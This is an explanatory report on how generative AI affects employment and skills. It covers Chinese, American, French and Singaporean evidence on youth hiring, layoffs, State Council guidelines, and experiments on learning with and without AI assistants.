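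The third possibility is that people are there only until the AI improves. Alibaba's experiments took place in 2024, and AI agents have become much more common since. In BCG's 2026 survey, 30 percent of respondents said their organisations had built agents into their workflows, up from 13 percent a year earlier. A newer agent might finish far more than 35 percent of the standard chats alone, and Alibaba might trust it with more than 5.8 percent of all chats. The results on frustrated customers may last longer, because a better agent would still face customers angry about a rule it cannot change.

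A company can test these explanations because they lead to different predictions. If workers are filling gaps in the AI's abilities, they should have to take over fewer chats with each new version of the AI. If they add judgment that AI lacks, results should get worse without them. If they are there for legal reasons, results should stay the same.

An insurer could try this with small claims by letting AI settle a random 5 percent of them without a human check. Specialists could later review those claims alongside a sample that employees had checked. If the checked claims contained fewer mistakes, the insurer could compare the value of the mistakes avoided with the cost of the employees' time. If both groups had about the same number of mistakes, it could move the employees to claims where customers ask for an exception.

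## What the findings mean for jobs

Ernst told 陈 that total employment has changed little so far and that unemployment has not risen markedly. However, he expects a structural problem for young people as more companies adopt AI and find business models that use it. He said that people now entering the labour market were educated before generative AI, and that many of the tasks in junior and entry-level jobs are the ones AI takes over most easily.

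The first cause should fade, since each year's graduates will have had longer to learn with AI. A student who finished a four-year degree in summer 2026 started it a few months before ChatGPT came out. The second may last, because a company that has automated its junior work has little reason to return that work to new graduates.

### What the unemployment rate misses

AI may lead companies to lay off workers, hire fewer newcomers, or change what people do in the jobs that remain. The unemployment rate reflects only some of these effects because it counts people who are out of work and looking for a job, which leaves out anyone who has settled for a worse one.

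*How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, a Caixin Global article by Sangdan Baimu and Tang, describes how Wu Qiong (a pseudonym) automated her own data reports at her boss's request. In April her company, a web developer that had moved into AI a year earlier, closed her 50-person department and, by her estimate, laid off more than 60 percent of its staff. Wu now works in traditional manufacturing for 30 percent less pay, so she still counts as employed in the statistics. Automation is not the only possible reason for the layoffs, because the company's AI business had failed to make a profit.

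Economists at Bloomberg warn that a surge in "flexible employment" is hiding deeper weakness in the Chinese labour market. Graduates who deliver meals while looking for an office job don't count as unemployed, and neither do those who stay at university for another degree. China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2 percent in 2025 (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*), and it could stay at that level for some time while entry-level jobs get scarcer.

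### Why productivity does not settle the number of jobs

The insurer's customer service staff process 15,000 items a day, which still takes 300 people at the new rate of 50 items each. If only the original 6,000 items came in, 120 people could handle them, and the insurer would have no work for the other 180.

The same productivity gain can therefore leave employment unchanged or cut it by 60 percent, depending on how much work there is. At the new rate, the insurer would need more than 300 people only if it received more than 15,000 items a day.

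Lower prices can bring in more work, but this insurer's savings would barely affect its prices. If customer service makes up 5 percent of the cost of a policy, handling each item with 60 percent less labour cuts the total cost by 3 percent. Even if the insurer passes the full saving on to customers and sells 6 percent more policies, it would receive about 6,360 items a day, enough work for 127 people.

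A translation agency, by contrast, spends most of its money on wages, so it could cut its prices by more than half if its translators became 2.5 times as productive. It would need 20 percent more translators if customers then ordered three times as much, and 20 percent fewer if they ordered twice as much.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the same two effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can raise productivity and so increase demand for labour. The Treasury concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because companies' use of AI is still recent and modest.

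An insurer with too many employees can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of its customer service staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, 300 people become about 123 in four years. The people who miss out are those it would have hired, and most of them will be young, because customer service is often a first job.

### Chinese evidence on hiring and layoffs

Zhaopin's figures fit this pattern. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report that hiring demand on the platform changed as follows between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

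| Type of job | Change in hiring demand |
|---|---|
| Editing | −29% |
| Customer service | −23% |
| Visual design | −21% |
| AI engineers | +17% |
| AI trainers and similar basic data jobs | +17% |
| Jobs requiring skills with large language models | +73% |
| AI product managers | +81% |

The percentages do not show whether the new jobs make up for the lost ones. If Zhaopin had 100,000 openings for customer service and 5,000 for AI product managers, customer service would have lost 23,000 openings and AI product management would have gained about 4,000. The figures also come from one platform and measure demand for staff, not hiring. The article gives no figure for all jobs on Zhaopin. If demand fell by 15 percent overall, most of the decline in customer service would have little to do with AI in particular.

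Companies are also changing what jobs involve. Li Meng, a 35-year-old designer whom Sangdan Baimu and Tang interviewed, lost her job after eight years and found that employers now combined visual design, video editing, social media and AI image generation in one position. Monthly pay had dropped from about 10,000 yuan to between 5,000 and 8,000. Zhaopin's vice president Li Qiang said demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 but had begun to recover by 2026 because companies now want people who can also negotiate and receive clients, which he described as "merging several positions into one".

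When a company merges two jobs, one worker's tasks change and the other worker loses their position. Merging jobs can also make a company look more productive than it is. Some music streaming platforms dismissed the contractors who sorted songs, believing AI could do the work, but the remaining employees ended up doing much of it. A publicist at a distribution company told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that enquiries the platforms used to answer in five minutes now took half a day.

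The reporters sought out these people because AI had affected them badly. Broader evidence from Europe is less dramatic. *From Exposure to Adoption*, a 2026 study of European workplaces, finds that workers in jobs with more AI more often reported changes in their tasks. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for occupation and country, and the study concludes that early use of generative AI had no detectable effect on the tasks people said their jobs involved. It does not rule out larger changes since then, or changes in what employers ask of new recruits.

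Economists usually rate an occupation's exposure to AI from a list of its tasks, but *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that this list goes out of date if companies redesign jobs as they adopt AI. Researchers may then record a decline in an occupation that has partly turned into another one.

Layoffs are harder to count than job advertisements. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026), which draws on interviews by Reuters, describes companies that want to adopt AI quickly without laying off so many people at once that officials worry about social stability. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division said the company had begun reducing staff in some areas and would probably continue through gradual cuts and attrition. A senior manager at a financial technology company said every big Chinese technology firm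 was already restructuring and that AI was largely replacing marketing and front-end jobs.

The engineer was describing his or her own employer, so that account is stronger evidence than one manager's view of a whole industry. Neither gave numbers. A company that leaves positions empty has nothing to announce, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company that has stopped growing.

In the same article, Citigroup estimates that 9.6 percent of all Chinese jobs are at high risk of displacement by AI, as are 13.6 percent of jobs held by people in their twenties. Bloomberg reported a Citigroup estimate of 70 million workers. That is 9.6 percent of the roughly 730 million people employed in China, so the two figures probably come from the same analysis.

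Neither article explains how Citigroup defined high risk or when the jobs might disappear. Such estimates usually rate what AI could do, which is more than companies use it for. Yang reports in *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that Ernst made this point in Beijing earlier in 2026. Ernst cited research by the AI company Anthropic in which AI could in theory perform many tasks in well-paid jobs, but actual use lagged because of regulation, the difficulty of connecting systems and the need for human oversight. Citigroup also put the risk for people in their twenties about 40 percent above the average. This comparison may be the more useful part of its estimate because it depends less on how the bank defined high risk.

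### Young workers in the United States and France

The best figures that follow individual workers by age and occupation are American, and there are no comparable Chinese data. They come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over.

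Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

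French researchers found a similar problem in different data. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues looked at hires and departures as well as total employment.

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding for young people | Employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace | Permanent hires have fallen more in exposed occupations |
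| People leaving their jobs | Separation rates fell in the most and least exposed occupations | Contract terminations also fell |
| Total employment | No widespread displacement | No significant difference between firms that use AI intensively and others |

In both countries, young people had more trouble getting jobs than keeping them. In the French press, the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

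The number of jobs can stay the same when hiring falls, if fewer people leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and each year 250 leave and employers hire 250 to replace them. If hiring drops by 28 percent to 180, but only 180 people leave, there are still 1,000 young workers. Those who already have a job may notice no change, but graduates have 70 fewer openings to apply for.

The American data also support Ernst's argument about complementarity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do, and separated requests that hand over a task from those that ask for help with one. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mainly ask for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. However, Claude's users may not be typical of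 workers in their occupations.

### AI or the economic slowdown?

In his earlier talk in Beijing, Ernst said young people's difficulties were "mostly related to the current economic slowdown, more than to specific AI". Yang reports that unemployment in China was then 16.1 percent among 16-to-24-year-olds and 7.2 percent among 25-to-29-year-olds. Ernst noted that the youth rate was above 20 percent in some European countries. He did think AI was affecting entry-level jobs and software engineering, which is consistent with his warning in September. He was more worried about "algorithmic collusion", which he thought could quietly erode wages and safety at work. Economists generally use that term for when software at competing companies ends up setting similar prices or wages without any agreement between the companies.

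Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap they found, but some of their evidence points to AI. The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after American interest rates had peaked, and it remained when they left out technology companies. A general slowdown would not obviously hurt young people most in occupations where AI takes over tasks.

But the estimate halves when the researchers account for education. In their main comparison, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9 points. After they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, the difference was 8 points, which could be due to chance.

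This doesn't rule out AI as a cause either. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from books. If so, its effect should appear in graduates' occupations, and removing the differences associated with education would also remove part of that effect. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Another reason for caution is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already developing differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cites Iscenko and Millet (2026), who argue that the fall in entry-level hiring may reflect broader economic forces.

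According to DG Trésor, some companies also use AI as a cover for layoffs with other causes. In China, many of the workers in Sangdan Baimu and Tang's article acknowledged that AI was not the only reason for layoffs, and the reporters named falling revenue and the slowdown as the main pressures.

The two causes can also act together. Suppose AI lets each employee do 10 percent more work, while a weak economy cuts a company's orders by 5 percent. The company would need 5 percent fewer staff with the slowdown alone, about 9 percent fewer with AI alone, and about 14 percent fewer with both. If orders had grown by 10 percent instead, it could have kept everyone. So the slowdown may explain why Chinese companies are using AI to save on staff rather than to grow, and fewer of them might do so in a stronger economy.

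Researchers could learn more by comparing hiring in occupations with high and low exposure to AI at the same companies, because both groups face the same economy. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a Peking University review of research on AI and inequality, 李 and 王 (2026) call for better measures of whether companies have actually adopted AI, and for more study of how reorganisation affects young people and junior workers.

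### Protecting jobs or protecting workers

Chinese courts have made it harder to dismiss someone because of AI. They have ruled against employers in at least three such cases, according to The Manila Times. Under the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings, companies must first retrain or reassign the employee. The Manila Times adds that companies need government approval to cut more than 10 percent of their workforce. (The Labour Contract Law is milder on this point. It also covers any cut of 20 people or more, but it asks companies to consult the union or staff and report their plan to the labour authorities, not to wait for approval.)

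These rules protect people who already have a contract but do little for graduates. They may make companies more reluctant to hire graduates, since a new employee will be expensive to dismiss if AI later takes over the work. This is probably not the main reason for weak hiring, because companies in the United States, where dismissal is much easier, also adjusted by hiring fewer young people.

Ernst's proposals place more weight on helping people find another job. He wants a complete social security system that replaces lost income and also includes active labour-market policy, which helps people who have lost a job, or are about to, find new work. One of his examples is Denmark's "flexicurity". Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, unemployment insurance replaces much of the lost pay for many workers, and the state offers job counselling and training while expecting the unemployed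 to look for work.

The Danish system would suit an economy in which AI moves work between companies, because it doesn't require the insurer to find new work for 180 people. It depends on good benefits and on other employers who are hiring, so a country that copied only the easy dismissals would leave workers worse off. In China, a system based on contributions would also fail to cover many people in flexible work. That problem would grow if, as Li Qiang of Zhaopin predicts may eventually happen, companies keep only 40 percent of their core staff as full-time employees.

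If Cai Fang is right that companies may replace workers before productivity improves, people will need benefits before AI produces the extra income to pay for them. Cai therefore wants governments to act now, while the effect on employment is still too small to appear in global economic data. One of his proposals in Yicai Global is to support industries such as services, where productivity is low and demand is highly elastic, meaning customers buy much more when prices fall. These industries resemble the translation agency more than the insurer's customer service department, so AI is more likely to create jobs in them.

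Ernst also wants employers to negotiate with workers' representatives, which the ILO calls social dialogue. Employees would learn which tools were coming and could prepare. With such negotiation, someone like Wu Qiong could have agreed on a new role before she automated her old one. In June 2026, the *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of China's official trade union organisation, also called for trade unions and workers' representatives to have a greater say, according to Bloomberg. It urged caution about any use of AI that aims only to reduce labour, and argued against leaving such decisions entirely to the market.

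### The State Council guidelines

On 23 October 2026, the Chinese government published guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists the areas as job creation, more employment-friendly use of AI, digital skills, employment services, labour and social security protections, and risk monitoring. The ministry responsible for employment had announced in January, eight months before the ILO published its brief, that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs.

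The General Office of the State Council addressed the guidelines to provincial governments and central government bodies, so most of the instructions are for officials. The full Chinese text contains few new obligations for companies.

| Measure | What the guidelines say | Does it bind employers? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, a buffer period before unemployment and help with new roles | Officials should encourage companies to try these when they introduce AI on a large scale | No |
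| Pay, rest, holidays, and health and safety | Officials should make companies respect workers' legal rights | Yes, under existing law |
| Discrimination, fake job advertisements and invasions of privacy through algorithms | Officials should act against violations | Yes, under existing law |
| Employment risk assessments | Authorities should carry them out when they review certain AI projects | Only indirectly, if a project needs their approval |

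The court rulings require companies to retrain or reassign people before dismissing them, which is stricter than anything in the first row. Companies can legally ignore the suggested buffer period, although those that depend on local officials for permits or subsidies may prefer not to.

The risk assessments apply mainly to AI projects in fields where companies need permission to enter the market and where many jobs may be at stake. The text does not require officials to reject a project if the assessment is bad. Sangdan Baimu and Tang reported that Ma Yide, a member of China's national legislature, had proposed a stricter plan, under which large companies themselves would have to report which jobs their AI would affect and how they would retrain people.

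Under the guidelines, officials should also introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous, and be careful about its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) notes that the guidelines also call for more "AI Plus". These aims are compatible when a mine sends a robot into a dangerous tunnel, but they conflict at a call centre. Local officials have a numerical target only for adoption.

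For people who lose their jobs, the government promises careers advice, training, job placement and help starting a business. Those with unemployment insurance should receive their benefits in full and on time. Graduates who have never worked will have paid no contributions, so the advice and training matter more to them than the insurance.

The guidelines may also help answer some open questions about AI and jobs in China. They ask government departments to share employment data, carry out special surveys of AI's effects and track which jobs it creates and replaces. If the surveys record new hires by age and occupation, and the government publishes the results, researchers could check whether young people's job prospects are worsening in the same occupations in China as in France and the United States.

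## What the findings mean for skills

Ernst expects workers to do well if their jobs complement AI, and whether a job does depends partly on the worker's skills. Some people don't know how to use AI. Others have skills that lose value because AI can do the same work, or that fade because they no longer practise them. Beginners may lose the simple tasks that their older colleagues learned from. A course on chatbots can help someone who has never used one, but it won't give a trainee the practice they would have got from doing work that a chatbot now does.

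### Three concerns about skills

An experiment in Argentina shows what a lack of AI skills can look like. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Of the 562 who were given an AI assistant, 91 never used it. Among the rest, people with more education gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste its whole answer into their reply. These differences were modest, however, and the assistant closed three quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. On this short, self-contained task, poor AI skills did not stop people from benefiting.

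Graphic designer Shweta Ratanpura's experience is an example of skills losing value. She won a bronze medal at the 2019 WorldSkills, an international vocational skills competition. At a WorldSkills seminar in Shanghai, she said AI could now finish in minutes what used to take a designer between an hour and a week, and that designers were losing projects as a result. 郭 (2026), in *当就业遇上AI*, reports that she took a master's degree in human-computer interaction and now designs user interfaces, an opportunity many other designers don't have.

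Skills can also fade while they are still valuable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of doctors who began using AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their detection rate in examinations without AI then fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the decline.

Trainee surgeons had trouble getting practice even before generative AI. Surgical robots let an expert control the whole operation from a console, so surgeons needed less help from trainees. Yao reports that the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working and that some trainees found their own. An office can have the same problem if AI writes the first drafts that new employees used to write.

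### Has the junior consultant learned?

At the talent-management firm in the ILO study, junior consultants now do work that used to need more senior staff. They may have become better consultants, or the software may be doing the difficult part. The quality of their work with AI doesn't show which is true. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they later perform without it. Their later performance indicates what they have learned.

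Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in skill as

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

where *K*₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start, and *K*₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use. The second measurement should include a test after some delay and problems the person has not seen before. The work they produce with AI does not appear in the formula.

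Suppose a consultant has to pick the ten best candidates from 200 applications. At first she finds four of the ten that an expert would choose. With AI she finds nine. After a year of using AI, she works for a new client without it and finds six, so she has learned something. But if colleagues who spent the year without AI now find seven, she has learned less than she would have from ordinary practice.

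The firm might reply that its consultants will always have AI. In that case, the important skill is noticing when the AI is wrong, and the firm could test for this skill by adding a few unsuitable candidates to the software's list. Consultants who remove them are using their own judgment. Yao cites an earlier study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

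Yao reports that during outages of an AI assistant at one call centre, employees who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. They had apparently retained some of its advice.

### Experiments on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn a new tool less well when AI helps them. According to Anthropic's summary, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never worked with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

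The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. (Anthropic's "17% lower" is the gap in percentage points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged about 33 percent. The other 12 asked it for explanations or questioned it about the code it had written, and averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Even so, using AI thoughtfully seems to have preserved learning rather than increased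 it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. A randomly chosen group had a chatbot. For the fraction problems, it already had the answers, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The table shows the results for those three problems.

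| Task | People analysed | Correct: had AI earlier | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is too high. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check without knowing any mathematics. Together with exclusions for inattention, the check removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's ability before giving anyone the chatbot, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

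How people used the chatbot mattered here too. In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping a problem. Employees who have to finish a report may persist longer.

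A trial with about 1,000 high-school students provides the best evidence that the tool's design affects learning, because the researchers randomly assigned students different versions of an AI maths tutor. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores by 17 percent on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent, and Fan reports no detectable loss on the exam.

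Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Fan reports that in one with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average person past about 61 percent of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another experiment, 968 people practised responding to someone with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and gave advice, much as a good supervisor would. They improved by almost one standard deviation in most of the skills measured.

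Cruces and colleagues found no harm on average when the Argentine participants lost their assistant. People with less education did slightly better afterwards than those who had never had it. However, the follow-up asked about the business problem that participants had just worked on, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis carefully could repeat it without being able to diagnose a different problem. The researchers avoid calling the result learning. Among people who had asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher in the follow-up.

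A company that judges employees by their work with AI may misjudge what they can do alone, although the error can be small. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues. Some could pay a small price for AI to show them where an object belonged. Everyone got faster with practice, but the group with the cheapest help improved about a third less than the group without help, though the study's size makes this weak evidence. The researchers then used performance in the middle of the experiment to predict performance at the end, when nobody had AI. The prediction was about 6 percent too high for people who had used AI.

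### From ten minutes to ten years

Most of these experiments tested people minutes after they had used AI, so they cannot show how it affects a consultant's skills over a career. The harm might fade as people learn to use the tool well, or because an occasional day without AI is enough to restore a skill. But it might also build up. Liu and colleagues suggest that people used to instant answers find working alone more tiring, so they ask AI even more often.

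A few studies cover longer periods. Fan reports an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without it. The delay is too long for annoyance at losing a chatbot halfway through a task to be the only explanation.

The case most similar to that of the junior consultants is a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers. AI improved their drafts while they had access to it. Yao reports that in a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed colleagues who never had, while junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. But the juniors' results were more often either poor or good, and the researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. The talent-management firm's juniors could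 be split in the same way, and an average would not show it.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with moderately stronger signs (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain. Users who also took part in elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss.

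Six percent is a small loss, but ratings measure people against one another, so they could stay the same even if AI caused every user to learn 20 percent less. The traces are also uncertain evidence of AI use, because the change in practice habits did not clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

Fan concludes that nobody yet has the data to say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Large sets of chatbot records show what people ask for but not what they can do afterwards, and the experiments that test this are small. Companies can also easily lose the evidence, as Alibaba did when it gave its assistant to all its customer service staff.

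Employers have reason to worry about lost practice before that evidence is available, because the benefits of using AI come first and any harm comes later. The talent-management firm gains from its juniors' AI-assisted work at once. If they don't learn to judge candidates, it may run short of good senior consultants in ten years, when some of the juniors will be working for competitors anyway. The firm could reduce this risk with little effort by having juniors write their own shortlist before they see the software's.

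### Who gets training and guidance

Large companies are more likely to train their staff. In an ILO study in Kuwait, 65 percent of large firms offered training, compared with 29 percent of smaller ones. BCG's 2025 survey found that only 18 percent of frontline employees in China had clear guidance from their leaders on using AI.

Newer Chinese figures look better but come from a select group. *专家解读职场人机协作新阶段* (郭博昊, 2026) reports research that Zhaopin did for its annual employer awards. Ninety percent of the winning companies had AI training for all staff, 40 percentage points more than the companies that did not win, so about half of those had it too. But companies that compete for such an award are probably more interested in training than most, and if the judges gave credit for training, the judging itself accounts for part of the gap.

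The 2025 figure on guidance and the 2026 figure on training are compatible even if nothing changed in between, because a company can offer everyone a course and still leave employees unsure whether they may paste a customer's file into a chatbot.

Almost all the professionals in Zhaopin's research use AI every week, so access is no longer the main obstacle for office workers in China. But 49.7 percent named working with AI tools and agents as an ability they most needed to improve, and 48.1 percent named identifying and controlling risks. A course that teaches only how to get answers faster would not teach workers to manage those risks.

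Employers see the gap too. 51job asked winners of its own employer award where the gap was widest between the abilities they needed and those their staff had. According to the *Beijing News* (2026), 66.7 percent named working with AI, up from 27.4 percent, and 78.9 percent made advanced use of AI a main goal of training. Both figures cover only award winners, and setting a training goal is easier than scheduling time for staff to learn.

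At the seminar in Shanghai, Bettina Schaller, president of the World Employment Confederation, said employees had no time to teach themselves AI and employers did not offer them opportunities to learn. She thought companies should set aside learning time and connect it to employees' tasks. This time may be hardest to get for the workers who need it most, because a call centre that measures staff by chats per hour loses output whenever someone attends a course.

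Experienced employees may also hesitate to pass on what they know if AI can copy it. Kang Yan of Zhaopin said companies should reward senior staff who turn their experience into methods that colleagues and even AI can reuse, because otherwise nobody will share their best skills.

### Ernst's proposals and Singapore's SkillsFuture

Ernst told Chen that universities, vocational colleges and secondary schools need to adapt quickly and include AI in their teaching. He also wants better lifelong learning, so that middle-aged and older people can learn to use AI tools in daily life.

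Young people may already be acquiring AI skills. In Zhaopin's research, 71 percent of university students said they had basically mastered AI tools or used them skilfully. The students were rating themselves, but the result suggests that graduates' lack of AI skills, one of Ernst's two reasons for worrying about them, is becoming less important than the loss of entry-level work. Teaching more AI in schools would do little about the loss of those jobs.

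The maths trial also suggests that schools should be careful how they introduce AI, since students with an ordinary chatbot did better on practice problems but worse in the later exam. Yao cites two large randomized trials in Chinese classrooms with similar results, in which students did worse when they used smartphones without structure and better when teachers guided them. A vocational college could let students use AI in their projects but base most of the grade on an exam without it, as a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has suggested for some courses.

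For adults, Ernst named SkillsFuture, Singapore's national training programme, as a model. He cited it alongside Danish flexicurity as an example of active labour-market policy, but it also serves people who want to improve in their current job. Citizens aged 40 and over receive S$4,000 in course credit, according to the Singapore Budget statement, and can apply for an allowance during longer training. *The Evolving SkillsFuture Movement*, from the Civil Service College, reports that about 500,000 people a year have taken part in government-supported programmes since 2018.

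Participants generally like the courses. SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency in charge, reported that over 82 percent of those surveyed said they could apply what they had learned to their jobs. Such satisfaction is weaker evidence of the courses' value than better jobs or higher pay would be.

*Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Education, covers 8,000 people who completed career-transition courses in information and communication technology between June 2022 and March 2025. Within six months, 44 percent had found a new role or job. The ministry had not tracked their wages, and it generally does not track whether people find jobs after shorter courses.

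Participants in another programme, the Career Conversion Programme, seem to do far better. *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, reports that about nine in ten stayed employed for at least two years and about seven in ten earned more than in their last job. But employers in this programme hire people before the training starts, so everyone has a job from the beginning. The employers would also probably choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

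None of these figures includes a comparison group. The 44 percent who found a new job are about 3,500 of the 8,000 learners. If 40 percent would have found one without the course, it helped about 320 people. If only 20 percent would have, it helped about 1,900. Where a course has more applicants than places, the government could measure the effect by allocating places by lottery and tracking both those who got a place and those who didn't.

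The Institute for Adult Learning (2025) in Singapore found that structured training alone does not significantly raise wages. How much skill people gain from training also depends on their education and on the skills their jobs demand. A clerk who learns to investigate difficult insurance claims will soon forget how if she returns to a job where software makes every decision.
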